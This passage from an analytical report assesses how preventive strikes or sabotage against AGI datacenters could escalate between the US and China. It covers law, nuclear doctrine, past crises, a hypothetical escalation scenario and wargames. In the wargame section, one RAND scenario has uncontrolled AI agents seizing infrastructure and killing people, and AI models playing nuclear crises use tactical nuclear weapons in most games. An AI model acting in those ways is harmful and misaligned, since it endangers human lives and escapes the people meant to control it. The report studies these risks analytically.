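But Stokes himself has discussed attacks on datacenters. Wilkins quotes him as saying that conventional weapons could destroy them. Wilkins also quotes a passage on how a "laggard state" might sabotage the leader's AGI through infiltration or cyberattack, in which Stokes suggests that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. At an online event a week after publication, Stokes said that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures. According to 愛傳媒, the measures he discussed ranged from diplomacy to military strikes on the datacenters that train and run Chinese AGI.

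Stokes also gave warnings that most of the headlines left out. According to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, on the French site Developpez.com, he described strikes as the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. He also acknowledged that bombing would cross a line that the United States and China had never crossed. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group, argued that the idea was too dangerous to consider, because striking Chinese datacenters over how China might use them in future would be extremely reckless and could start a war between two nuclear powers.

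Hartung makes a strong case against carrying out a strike, but a weaker one against rehearsing the decision. An exercise could reveal that officials would be acting on poor intelligence, or that striking several dozen targets would gain them only a year or two. American planning for an attack on China's nuclear programme in the 1960s revealed similar problems and helped persuade the president's advisers to hold back. More of the danger comes from making the exercise public, because Chinese officials who hear that Washington is studying when to bomb their datacenters cannot be sure it will decide against doing so.

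### Reactions in China

Guancha (2026), a nationalist Chinese news site, called the CNAS idea extremely reckless in its headline. It told readers that a think tank's report is not a decision by the American government, a distinction some Western headlines had obscured. But it objected that discussing an attack on civilian infrastructure so openly would poison relations, and that competition over technology is no reason to go to war.

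Hu Xijin, the former newspaper editor who called for retaliation against American territory, took the report more seriously because Stokes used to work on national security in the US government. He concluded that China should keep strengthening its nuclear arsenal, which he called its final trump card in a military confrontation with the United States. China was already expanding its arsenal for other reasons, and Hu does not make policy. But his argument shows how threats against datacenters could add to a nuclear arms race even if nobody carried them out.

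Peng Jiahao, the Shanghai researcher, rejected the comparison between AGI and nuclear weapons in his interview with 看看新闻. He said AGI would be a foundation for nearly all future technology, much like the internet, which nobody would call a weapon. If he is right, an attack would be harder to justify because it would destroy a great deal of ordinary economic activity. But an American planner might find an attack easier to justify, because a technology that strengthens every part of a rival's economy and armed forces is more threatening than a single weapon.

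Official Chinese statements from the same weeks were much milder and did not discuss attacks or how China would respond to sabotage or bombing. On 19 August, before the CNAS report appeared, the foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian responded to reports that the United States was pressing other countries to choose between American and Chinese AI partnerships. He opposed bloc confrontation over AI and called for an end to zero-sum thinking, according to Xinhua (2026). On 14 September, a reporter asked his colleague Guo Jiakun about American companies' claims that Chinese AI threatened the United States, and Guo replied that spreading such stories served nobody's interests, according to China.com (2026).

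A government can have good reasons to leave that question open. If China announced that any attack on a datacenter meant war, it might have to choose between fighting over a minor cyberattack and losing credibility. If it announced a milder response, an attacker might decide that it could accept that response. It is also unclear whether the United States has made plans. Stokes's advice that agencies should begin this work suggests that he knew of none, but a government would keep real plans secret.

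### The legal position

International law has separate rules for when a state may use force and for what it may attack once a war has begun. A preventive strike on a datacenter would probably break the first set. The United Nations Charter prohibits the use of force against another state, except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation. Many lawyers also accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen. The traditional test for this, from a dispute over a British raid on an American steamboat in 1837, requires a need for self-defence that is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A government worried about what a rival's AI could do in two years would probably fail this test, because it has time to deliberate.

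The Security Council applied the rules strictly in 1981, when it unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor, with the United States voting in favour. In 2002 the administration of George W. Bush argued for a broader idea of imminent threat in an age of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction, but few governments agreed. Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that a rival's sole control of superintelligence would be an imminent threat would broaden the idea further. The Security Council could neither authorise nor condemn an attack by the United States or China on the other, because each has a veto.

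The Charter also prohibits threats of force. In 1996 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, advised that declaring a readiness to use force is unlawful if the use of force itself would be. This raises a legal problem for MAIM, under which governments would warn their rivals that they might bomb datacenters. The lower rungs of its escalation ladder raise fewer legal problems. International law does not generally prohibit spying, and lawyers disagree about how much damage a cyberattack must do to count as a use of force.

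In a war, each side may attack only military objectives. Under a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, a building qualifies if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. The United States has not ratified this treaty but uses a similar definition and interprets it more broadly, to include some industries that sustain a war effort. A datacenter that serves only banks and shops would normally be protected as a civilian site, but one that an army relies on can lose that protection. Even then, the attacker must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

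If the Bahrain site really did military work, Iran therefore gave a legally recognised reason for attacking it. Iran would still have had to weigh the military advantage against the harm to civilians, and the same reason would not automatically justify attacking the two sites in the UAE. American and Chinese AI companies may find it increasingly hard to claim civilian protection for their own datacenters. A datacenter that only trains a commercial model contributes little to a war, but one that also runs the model for the armed forces could become a lawful target as soon as fighting starts.

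## Doctrine and past crises: how a strike could become nuclear

Bombing a nuclear power's datacenters would leave its nuclear weapons intact, so the danger lies in what the two governments do before and after the bombs fall. Nuclear use could come about in four ways:

1. The attacker uses a nuclear weapon from the start, because its other weapons cannot reach enough targets.
2. The victim deliberately answers a conventional attack or cyberattack with nuclear weapons.
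3. Attacks meant to stay limited also weaken the victim's nuclear forces, and the victim thinks this was the purpose.
4. A state that expects AI to make its nuclear weapons useless uses them while it still can.

### A nuclear weapon in the first attack

A government would probably consider this option last, after finding that its conventional weapons could not do enough damage. China is more likely than the United States to be in this position, because nearly all the missiles it could fire at the American mainland carry nuclear warheads.

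A high-altitude explosion would do the most widespread damage of the nuclear attacks at the top of Delaney's escalation ladder. It sends out an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can damage electronics and power lines. In 1962 an American test 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away. Delaney thinks that a few such explosions could set American AI back by years and that the United States probably could not intercept every missile if China launched several.

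The damage from a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse is hard to predict, which makes it less useful to an attacker. The Electric Power Research Institute (2019), in *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse and the Bulk Power System*, found that a single explosion could black out several states but would probably not bring down the national grid. An attacker might therefore break the long-standing norm against using nuclear weapons and delay its rival by only a few weeks.

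The attacker would also have to trust the victim to wait before retaliating. Until the last few minutes, a missile headed for a high-altitude explosion looks much like one headed for a city. According to the US Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* (2018), the United States keeps part of its nuclear force on alert every day and retains the option of launching it promptly. An American president might have less than half an hour to decide whether a few missiles were an attack on computers or the start of a general nuclear war. The explosion could also damage the satellites and radio links that would help the president tell which it was.

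The United States has far more conventional weapons that can reach China, but it is also looking for more nuclear options. In September 2026, *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) reported that a Pentagon review would recommend more ways to fight a limited nuclear war. This probably means buying more tactical nuclear weapons, which have shorter ranges and less explosive force than those aimed at cities and missile silos. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, co-wrote a 2022 report that recommended planning limited nuclear attacks on China's defence industry as well as its troops. A planner could easily count chip factories and military datacenters as defence industry.

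Admiral Richard Correll, who commands American nuclear forces, said that having more of these weapons would make adversaries less willing to consider using their own. Senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley disagreed in a letter on 24 November. They called tactical weapons "the gateway drug to nuclear destruction" because leaders may see them as more usable (Brett Wilkins, 2026, *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of "Tactical" Nuclear Weapons*). Both effects are possible, but the senators' worry seems more relevant to an attack on AI, since a president who wanted to destroy a deeply buried datacenter might have a small nuclear weapon and no conventional weapon that would work.

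### Deliberate retaliation: what the doctrines allow

To answer a non-nuclear attack with nuclear weapons, a victim would have to identify the attacker, decide that the damage was grave enough, and conclude that a conventional reply would be inadequate. It would also have to accept the risk of nuclear retaliation against its own territory. Governments publish some guidance on when they might use nuclear weapons in response to such an attack. The table draws on official texts in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (2026).

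| State | Declared policy on non-nuclear attacks | Recent changes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Might use nuclear weapons in "extreme circumstances", including some attacks on infrastructure | None in 2025 or 2026 |
| Russia | Might respond to a conventional attack that critically threatens its sovereignty or territory | Lower threshold since November 2024 |
| China | Promises never to use nuclear weapons first | Repeated the promise in November 2025 |
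| France | Might respond to any state's attack on its "vital interests", which it does not define, possibly with a single warning strike | Larger arsenal announced in March 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Might use nuclear weapons in extreme circumstances of self-defence, which it does not define | None in the 2025 defence review |

The American wording, which dates from 2018, allows for nuclear use in "extreme circumstances", which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Its examples are attacks on the civilian population or infrastructure of the United States and its allies, and attacks on nuclear forces, their command systems or the sensors that warn of an attack. The list does not mention datacenters or specify what kind of weapon the attacker must use. A president could therefore apply it to a cyberattack that cut off power to a region, but could also decide that a ruined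 datacenter did not qualify.

The Biden administration's 2022 review also kept the option of using nuclear weapons first. Colby told senators in March 2026 that there would be no new formal review and called the policy from President Trump's first term "very good", according to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*. In August he and Correll confirmed that the policy had not changed, though the weapons available to carry it out might change.

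On 19 November 2024, Vladimir Putin approved a new nuclear doctrine that loosened Russia's conditions for nuclear use, *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (Russian Foreign Ministry, 2024). The 2020 version allowed nuclear use against a conventional attack that threatened "the very existence of the state". The new one requires only that such an attack pose a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus, according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*.

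Two of the conditions in the Russian text could matter in a dispute over AI. Russia might use nuclear weapons if an enemy disabled state or military infrastructure that Russia's nuclear forces need to respond. It might also do so if it had reliable evidence that large numbers of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones were crossing its border. A large conventional raid on Russian datacenters could meet the second condition before anyone in Moscow knew what the missiles would hit. But Russia has few frontier AI projects to attack, so these conditions are more likely to apply if it sabotages someone else's project and faces heavy conventional retaliation.

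China's pledge is the strictest. Its 2019 defence white paper rules out first use "at any time and under any circumstances", and China repeated the pledge in a November 2025 white paper on arms control. Taken literally, the pledge means China would not use nuclear weapons even if the United States bombed every Chinese datacenter.

Many American officials doubt that China would keep the pledge in such a case, and Chinese strategists have themselves debated its limits. A Chinese military textbook from 2004, *The Science of Second Artillery Campaigns*, discusses lowering the threshold for nuclear deterrence if an enemy threatens conventional attacks on nuclear power stations, large dams or major cities. Scholars disagree about whether this means using nuclear weapons or only threatening to use them. Another argument is that a nuclear reply to a conventional attack on China's nuclear forces would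 not really be first use, because the attack would have the same effect as a nuclear one. Datacenters are not on the textbook's list, but a government that thought AI would decide its future might value them as highly as a dam.

The 2025 white paper also describes work on early warning and rapid response. If China became able to launch its missiles before incoming ones landed, it could break its no-first-use pledge by mistake, because a false alarm would look like a nuclear attack.

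Doctrine is a poor guide to what a leader would do. Russian leaders sent mixed signals in late 2026. On 1 October, Putin said that weapons of mass destruction must never be used (*Putin Says World Is Living Through Dangerous Moment*, The Moscow Times, 2026). In November, he joined Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in reaffirming that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, according to the state outlet Sputnik (Blinova, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, 2026). Days later, Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy head of Russia's Security Council, wrote that Western countries could force Russia into a nuclear strike on Ukraine by supplying Kyiv with nuclear weapons (*Оглашено условие нанесения ядерного удара России по Украине*, Lenta.ru, 2026).

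Published conditions for nuclear use can also restrain a government. In *The limits of nuclear threats*, the arms control researcher Pavel Podvig (2026) describes how Russia's threats at the start of its 2022 invasion of Ukraine met almost universal condemnation. Russian officials then denied any plan to use nuclear weapons there and pointed to the conditions in their doctrine. A country that threatened nuclear war over a datacenter might face the same reaction, especially if its own doctrine seemed to rule out nuclear use in that case.

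### Attacks that stayed conventional

Several nuclear-armed states have recently suffered serious attacks on their own territory, and none has responded with nuclear weapons.

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine used drones hidden in lorries to attack bombers at air bases deep inside Russia. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and around half of those destroyed. Some of these bombers can carry nuclear weapons, so Russia could have argued that the attack met its doctrine's conditions for using nuclear weapons, but it replied with conventional missiles and drones. Ukrainian troops had also occupied part of Russia's Kursk region from August 2024. Putin said in May 2025, a month before the drone attack, that there had been no need for nuclear weapons (Savenko, 2026, *Россия расширила условия ядерной доктрины, почему это не привело к применению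 оружия*).

This case is the closest to a strike on AI in its choice of target. Ukraine destroyed rare and expensive equipment that Russia cannot easily replace and that matters to its standing as a great power. But Russia still had its missiles and submarines, was gaining ground in the war, and knew that Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to follow up with.

India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, fought for four days in May 2025. India fired missiles at what it called terrorist camps after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. The fighting spread to air bases, including one near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. Pakistan indicated that the body controlling its nuclear weapons would meet, then denied that any meeting was planned. A ceasefire followed the same day. One nuclear power can therefore bomb another without causing a nuclear war,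 but a limited conflict can quickly move close to nuclear targets. Neither government thought it was fighting for its survival, and each could tell its public that it had won.

Iran fired hundreds of missiles and drones at Israel in 2024. In June 2025 it fired about 550 ballistic missiles, which killed around 30 people. Israel, which has never acknowledged its nuclear weapons, intercepted most of the missiles and had air superiority over Iran, so it had little reason to consider a nuclear response.

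The war of October 1973 came closer to a struggle for survival. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel by surprise, and for several days some Israeli leaders feared that their defences would collapse. Colby, Cohen and colleagues (2013) concluded in *The Israeli "Nuclear Alert" of 1973* that Israel probably took some preliminary steps to ready its nuclear weapons or the missiles that could carry them. Israel did not use its nuclear weapons, and the danger passed once its army recovered.

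Together these cases suggest that deliberate nuclear retaliation for a limited strike on datacenters is unlikely. The victim would lose a valuable project but keep its cities, its armed forces and a good chance of rebuilding. Delaney cautions that the victim might see the attack as more hostile than the attacker intended, because AI is so closely tied to economic and military power. Even so, a country such as the United States could respond in many conventional ways.

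The cases are less reassuring about how the attacker would behave. Ukraine, India and Iran each had limited aims, or lacked the means to do much more. A state that bombed a rival's AI project would do so because it thought its survival was at stake. If the attack failed, it would still think so, and would have to choose between accepting defeat and attacking with greater force.

### Inadvertent escalation

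Two governments can also come close to nuclear war without either choosing it. *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (Posen 1982) explains how this could have happened in a war between NATO and the Soviet Union in northern Europe. NATO's navies planned to protect shipping by hunting Soviet attack submarines, and they might also have sunk submarines carrying nuclear missiles in the same waters. Air raids on Soviet radars, meant to protect NATO's aircraft, would also have opened a path for nuclear bombers. Soviet leaders would have seen their nuclear forces shrink without knowing whether NATO intended it.

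Posen thought this could happen even with careful political leaders. Armed forces like to attack, and weapons used to defend one side often threaten the other. In wartime, leaders also receive information that is late, incomplete or wrong.

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped small practice charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the exhausted captain wanted to use it, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped talk him out of it.

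James Acton (2018) extended Posen's argument to command systems in *Escalation through Entanglement*. Nuclear and conventional forces increasingly share the same satellites, radars and communications, which he calls entanglement. An American satellite that would detect a nuclear attack, for example, also helps to shoot down conventional missiles. An enemy might attack it for the second reason and seem to be preparing for the first. Acton describes three ways this could lead to nuclear use:

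- The victim misinterprets the attack as preparation for a nuclear strike.
- The victim fears that further attacks will leave it unable to retaliate, and feels pressure to act before then.
- The victim was relying on the damaged system to limit the harm from a nuclear war, for instance by finding the enemy's launchers, and is tempted to act before it loses that ability.

A raid on datacenters carries all of these risks, because an attacker could rarely hit only the buildings. The attacker's aircraft and missiles would have to get past radars and air defences that also protect nuclear bases. A cyberattack on a datacenter's power supply could spread through the grid to military sites. If the armed forces used the datacenter to analyse warning signals, destroying it would directly damage the nuclear warning system.

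China's nuclear and conventional forces are particularly hard to tell apart. Its Rocket Force operates both kinds of missiles, and its DF-26 can carry either kind of warhead. In a war over Taiwan, American pilots would have good reason to destroy DF-26 launchers that threatened their ships and bases. Neither they nor Chinese commanders could be certain which launchers mattered for nuclear retaliation.

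Attacking an AI's sources of data could be worse than attacking its datacenters. In workshops that RAND held in 2017, researchers asked officials and specialists how they would stop an adversary from using AI to track their nuclear forces. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) reports that some participants suggested attacking the sensors and communications that supplied the AI with data. This would be more practical than destroying the AI itself, but it would mean attacking the kind of shared systems that Acton warns about.

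The United States and China also seem to worry about different dangers. *Dangerous Confidence?* (Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel, 2019) draws on Chinese military writings and interviews with Chinese experts. It finds that Chinese strategists doubt that anyone could control a nuclear war once it began, but are fairly confident that a conventional war with the United States would not become nuclear. American strategists worry more about accidental escalation and are more hopeful about keeping a nuclear war limited. China might therefore take conventional risks that it thinks are safe, and the United States might respond with a nuclear strike that it thinks it can control.

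The war in Ukraine, however, shows that damage to a country's nuclear forces and warning systems does not automatically lead to nuclear use. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a radar near Armavir, in southern Russia, that watches for nuclear missiles. A year later Ukraine hit bombers that form part of Russia's nuclear forces. Russia did not respond to either attack with nuclear weapons. But Russia had no reason to fear a nuclear strike from Ukraine while its radar was out of action, whereas China could not rule out an American one if American missiles hit the same kind of target.

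### Using nuclear weapons before losing them

A state could also use nuclear weapons because it expected AI to disarm it. Its leaders would have to believe that their deterrent was about to fail, that they could not repair it in time, and that a rival would take advantage. They would also have to prefer nuclear war to whatever they expected the rival to do.

That last judgement would rarely make sense. Suppose leaders put their loss from a disarming nuclear attack at 100. Striking first might destroy some of the enemy's weapons and reduce their loss to 90, but it would make the war certain. It would be better only if they thought the enemy was more than 90 percent likely to be about to attack. If they expected blackmail instead, and put that loss at 40, striking first would be worse even if the blackmail were certain.

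Leaders are therefore very unlikely to launch a whole arsenal out of fear of a future AI unless they think an attack is already on its way. A nuclear threat, or a limited nuclear attack on the rival's AI project or satellites, is more plausible. Leaders could tell themselves that a limited attack was a warning and that their remaining weapons would deter retaliation.

Geist and Lohn, like Mueller, stress what states believe about a rival's AI. They add that a nearly effective system for finding launchers could be more dangerous than one that already works, because the threatened state still has weapons it can use and reason to think it will soon lose them.

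Experts at the RAND workshops disagreed about whether the fear would be justified. One group, mostly nuclear specialists, thought AI could track an enemy's launchers. Another, which included a prominent AI researcher, thought defenders could always fool it with misleading data. A government advised by the first group might panic over a system that the second group would consider easy to defeat.

According to the 2018 review, a breakthrough that exposed American nuclear forces or their command systems to attack would "dramatically affect" nuclear policy. The review does not suggest a first strike, and the most likely early reactions would be to build more weapons, disperse them or put more of them on alert. In November 1983, for example, the Soviet Union put some nuclear-capable aircraft in Eastern Europe on higher alert during Able Archer, a NATO exercise that simulated nuclear war. Soviet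 leaders did not launch an attack, and historians disagree about how seriously they feared one from NATO.

Besides the added risk of accidents and false alarms, Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* warns of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other's AI with near-paranoid intensity.

Some American statements in 2026 could reduce China's fear of losing its deterrent. Colby said in August that because both countries have nuclear weapons, neither will be able to "absolutely dominate" the other. According to Liang, NBC News reported that the Pentagon's review would put less emphasis on destroying an enemy's nuclear forces before they could retaliate. If China believed this, it would have less reason to fear a disarming strike. But the same review would give the United States more small nuclear weapons, and Colby said he feared a regional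 war with local nuclear use more than a massive attack on the United States, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

### From sabotage to nuclear use: a scenario

The following hypothetical crisis shows how several of these dangers could combine. An American company's AI now does most of its research. Chinese intelligence thinks that within a year the AI may be able to find China's missile submarines.

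1. Chinese hackers secretly corrupt a training run. The company may blame a software fault, or the American government may complain in private and improve its security, as governments usually do after spying. In either case the crisis ends here.

2. The company goes back to a saved copy of the model and carries on. Washington could instead offer talks on limiting the most dangerous research. Delaney suggests that an American government could present a pause as a response to its own safety concerns, which would look less like surrender.

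3. China attacks the datacenter's power supply. The damage spreads through the regional grid, and people die in hospitals and on the roads. This now fits the American description of an attack on infrastructure. The president could still choose a limited reply, such as sanctions or a cyberattack on the hackers' own computers.

4. The United States shuts down a Chinese military network that the hackers used. Unknown to the Americans, some missile brigades use it as well, and Beijing loses contact with them. A call between the two leaders could clear this up, if China believed the explanation. Backup radios might also restore contact before anyone panicked.

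5. China moves its mobile missiles out of their garrisons and sends more submarines to sea. American satellites see this, and the United States raises its own alert. The Soviet-Chinese crisis of 1969 ended at about this stage, with China on alert and both sides in talks.

6. A Chinese missile sinks an American ship that has been following one of the submarines. The United States bombs coastal radars and missile launchers. Some of the launchers turn out to carry nuclear warheads. Both governments could still accept a ceasefire, as India and Pakistan did after bombing each other's air bases, because neither has lost a city.

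7. China's generals report that a disarming attack has begun and ask for permission to fire one nuclear weapon at an American base as a warning. China's leaders could refuse, because of their pledge or because they think enough submarines have survived. If they agree, the conflict has become nuclear.

Even then, the conflict might not become a general nuclear war. The United States could respond with conventional weapons, one nuclear weapon or hundreds.

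Nobody in this story wants a nuclear war, and every decision has a defensible reason. The crisis becomes harder to stop as it goes on. To use invented numbers, if the chance of stopping were two-thirds at each of the seven points, the crisis would reach nuclear use about once in 2,200 times. If deaths, public anger and military alerts cut that chance to one-third at each of the last three points, it would do so about once in 270 times. The example illustrates why a crisis that has already killed people is much more dangerous than one confined to computers. Delaney puts the chance that the United States would back down after effective Chinese sabotage at around 60 percent. The other 40 percent or so includes many outcomes short of war.

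### What a nuclear exchange would do to climate and food

The wider consequences depend mostly on how many cities burn. A single high-altitude explosion would start few fires, and a few weapons used on remote military sites would probably have little effect on the world's climate, though they could kill many people nearby. Large city fires could send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would block sunlight for years and shorten growing seasons. Lili Xia and colleagues (2022, *Nature Food*) used models of climate, crops and fisheries to estimate the effects. They estimated that a war between India and Pakistan with 100 weapons of about the size used on Hiroshima would kill 27 million people directly and leave about 255 million more without food two years later. If the two countries used 500 larger weapons, the figures were 164 million and 2.5 billion. For a war between the United States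 and Russia with more than 4,000 weapons, they were 360 million and over 5 billion. A war between the United States and China could fall anywhere in this range, depending on how many weapons each side used and which targets they hit. The hunger estimates assume that international trade in food stops, and they depend on how much soot the fires would produce and how high it would rise. Reisner and colleagues (2018), in *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, found that most of the soot from a 100-weapon war would stay low enough for rain to wash it out, so the cooling would be slight. The US National Academies (2025) reviewed the evidence in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* and found large uncertainties at every stage, from how much material would burn to how societies would cope with failed harvests.

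## Exercises, surveys and forecasts

Researchers have used tabletop exercises to put people in roughly the position of a government deciding how to respond to a rival's AI. Players act as officials or companies, hear how a crisis is unfolding and choose what to do. Opinion surveys and forecasts also give some idea of how people might choose and how likely a war is.

### RAND's crisis exercises

RAND runs a series of exercises called Day After AGI. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 sessions in about a year, covering nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of players' time. Each session lasts two hours, which works out to about 13 players per session. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the number of sessions in the hundreds. In a typical session, the players act as the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise an American president on national security. They recommend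 a response to a crisis, then the crisis changes and they have to decide again.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the scenario, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has passed a threshold that it regards as AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

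Players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Players' beliefs about that advantage also affected how seriously they considered options that might help American AI but make a crisis with China harder to control. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about AI's danger to humanity wanted to slow China's progress or speed up America's. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China.

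Slowing China's progress could mean anything from tighter export controls to sabotage, so these results don't show how many players would have approved an attack. Many of the players' ideas were peaceful, such as investing more money, relaxing energy regulations and giving AI companies access to sensitive government data. But the sessions suggest that officials who read the same intelligence could disagree about attacking because they disagree about AI. Believing that the first country to build AGI gains a lasting advantage made players more aggressive, and the same belief favours attack in the formal models.

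*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a separate report in the same series, describes four sessions of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. In the scenario, an attacker takes over vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power networks, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. The players do not know who is responsible, or whether it was hackers at all.

If China was responsible, the players considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also prevent Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If an AI was acting on its own, they wanted to work with China immediately to shut down networks and stop it from spreading. They could not prepare for war with China and ask for its help at the same time. They also favoured more aggressive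 action because they did not know whether more attacks were coming.

A week later in the scenario, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. A government that had mobilised against China would have moved towards war with a country whose help it urgently needed. The players therefore wanted better ways to trace an AI agent to its owner and to tell an accident from an attack.

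Players treated a cyberattack as an act of war once it had killed people at home, although no missile had been fired. The cyberattacks on the MAIM escalation ladder carry the same risk, because an attack on a datacenter's power supply could accidentally kill people.

Current or former senior decision-makers filled only 7 of the 50 places in these four sessions. Current or former government staff filled another 10, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere the remaining 33. The mix varied widely between sessions, with junior analysts making up nine of the 12 players in one and current or former officials making up all 11 in another.

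### Intelligence Rising

The players in RAND's scenarios all advise the American president, so no player decides how China would respond. Intelligence Rising, a game developed by researchers in Britain and the United States, usually has one team for the United States, one for China, and two for technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports what three facilitators learned from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

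Each turn represents about two years. The teams choose two policies and decide which AI research to pursue, in secret if they like. The facilitator then decides what happens, using dice for some outcomes. The race is for "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

In quite a few games, the side losing the race attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. In a typical case, the Chinese government and Tencent launched a cyberattack on Alphabet's project, hoping to halt it or steal the results. Players used nuclear weapons in a few games. The facilitators think losing teams felt justified in attacking because no treaty guaranteed their country's independence after the race, so the winner's AI seemed to threaten their country's existence. China was more likely to attack when two American companies were racing each other and neglecting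 safety.

In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan mainly to control its chip factories. Disrupting the supply of chips slowed AI progress but didn't stop it, much as in the simulation of strikes on computing power. Military conflict never improved the outcome, partly because it destroyed datacenters and safety research and gave the survivors a reason to rush.

Players seemed to think that cyberattacks broke fewer norms than military force. Yet building up cyber weapons could destabilise the game more than building up armed forces, perhaps because a team could do it in secret. This is a problem for MAIM, which relies on cyberattacks to keep a conflict limited. A government may find such attacks easier to order, while its rival may assume the worst because it can't see what the government has prepared.

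Some findings suggest that the losing side might be able to catch up without attacking. Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events in the games, and more than one team often reached the most advanced AI on the last turn. Even so, the facilitators became much more worried about direct military conflict over AI as they ran more games.

The AI Futures Project also runs tabletop exercises. In one, the Chinese team considered both uncontrolled AI and American dominance unacceptable, but had only about nine months before superintelligence arrived. It could not persuade the United States to accept a pause. At one point, conventional missiles destroyed datacenters containing much of the world's compute. Taiwan then became more important, because each month's new chips made up a larger share of the remaining compute. This fits the simulation's finding that chip production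 matters more than existing datacenters, though it is only one game.

### How much the games can show

Games like these can show what information players ask for, which beliefs divide them, and how one decision leads to another, but not how often a real government would attack. Girven describes the aim of RAND's exercises as "not prediction but preparedness".

The small number of games is one limit on this evidence. Even if half of all groups would order a strike in a given scenario, there is about a 6 percent chance that none of four groups would. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say nuclear weapons appeared in "a few" of their 43 games but do not give the number. If it was three, that is 7 percent of games, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 19 percent.

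Even that range would apply only to similar games with similar players. Five of the 43 games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk, and most of the others had players who worked on AI or were training to do so. None of the in-person games took place in China. The Chinese strategy in these games is therefore mostly what players in the West think China would do.

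The design of Intelligence Rising may also encourage attacks. Its facilitators call it implicitly zero-sum, meaning that one team's gain tends to be another's loss. The game ends soon after someone develops the most advanced AI, so a team that attacks on the last turn does not face the long-term consequences. The same three people helped design the game, judged many of its outcomes and wrote about the results. They had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They acknowledge most of these problems.

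The players may also have known the theories that their behaviour seems to support. Someone who has read that the losing side in an AI race will want to attack may do so when playing that side. Both the Intelligence Rising games and the RAND sessions described here took place before Iran hit Amazon's datacenters in March 2026. Players today might find an attack on a datacenter easier to imagine, or know more about how long the damage lasts.

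*Confronting Armageddon* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2024) describes a more traditional wargame about Taiwan, which CSIS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran 15 times. The pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when China's invasion was close to failing in a way that might threaten the Communist Party's rule. American diplomacy that offered China a way out did more to prevent nuclear use than nuclear threats did. A state that had bombed a rival's datacenters without stopping the rival's AI might be in a similar position, because it would have taken a huge risk and still expect to lose.

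Some researchers have AI models play both sides of a nuclear crisis. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) discusses an experiment by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, who set three leading models against each other in 21 match-ups. Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of the games. But in another AI-played crisis, described in *War on the Rocks*, two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute avoided war in the first two rounds, even after the researchers gave one of them new tactical nuclear weapons. These different results suggest that the outcome depends heavily on the set-up. They are also weak evidence of how human leaders would act, because those leaders would have their own country to lose.

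### What the public would support

Surveys on other kinds of preventive attack give some idea of whether voters would hold a government back. In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013), Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks asked people in the United States and Britain about striking a country that was developing nuclear weapons, and randomly varied how they described it. Among both Americans and Britons, support was more than 10 percentage points lower if the target was a democracy. Respondents saw a democracy as less threatening and thought attacking it would be more immoral, but they did not expect the attack to harm their own country much more.

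This result agrees with Fuhrmann and Kreps's finding that governments are more likely to attack the nuclear facilities of authoritarian states. The survey suggests that American voters would object less to a strike on China than to one on a democracy with the same AI. But the country it described did not yet have nuclear weapons, and people might think very differently about attacking one that could destroy their cities.

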